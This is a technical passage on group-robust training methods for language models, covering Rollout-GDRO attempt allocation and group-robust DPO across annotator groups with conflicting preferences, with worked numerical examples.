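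Panaganti and colleagues also tested a separate method, Rollout-GDRO, which varies the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 12 while keeping the average at four. More attempts reduce the noise in the gradient. If the noise variance for problems in bin $b$ is $v_b/n_b$ with $n_b$ attempts, the best allocation makes $n_b$ proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For two equally common bins with $v_b$ equal to 1 and 9, this gives 2 and 6 attempts. The average noise variance is 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four attempts each.

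The relative gains in pass@8 were 10.64%, 10.59% and 9.20%, similar to those of Prompt-GDRO. Giving selected problems more computation can therefore help about as much as reweighting them.

### Preferences of different groups of people

Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on these pairs without a separate reward model. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-h})$, where

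$$h=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_0$ those under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the original model did.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a robust objective to this kind of training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The groups can be annotators with different preferences, such as people from different countries. The objective has the same minimax form as before, with $L_g$ as the average DPO loss on group $g$'s pairs, and each pair's gradient is multiplied by its group's weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization, also abbreviated GRPO, is a different method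 that does not reweight groups of people.

Suppose annotators fall into two groups, with 80% preferring one answer to a question and 20% preferring the other. Ordinary DPO converges to a modelled probability, $1/(1+e^{-h})$, of 0.8 for the majority's choice. The majority's loss is then 0.22 and the minority's is 1.61. Group DRO moves the probability to 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. The minority's loss falls, but only because the model no longer learns a preference between the answers. If a model must respond identically to everyone, no choice of group weights can make it satisfy both groups.

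When groups don't contradict each other, the model may be able to rank every training pair correctly. Because the DPO loss is a logistic loss in $h$, the group weights may then gradually lose their effect, as they do in linear models. The theorems do not cover language models, but the same could happen in long preference training on a small dataset.

Telling the model which group a user belongs to removes the contradiction between groups, because the model can then learn a different response for each. The 2024 paper describes earlier work that put group information into prompts and trained a separate module to choose examples for the language model, without fine-tuning the model itself. Unlike Group DRO, this approach requires group information when people use the model.
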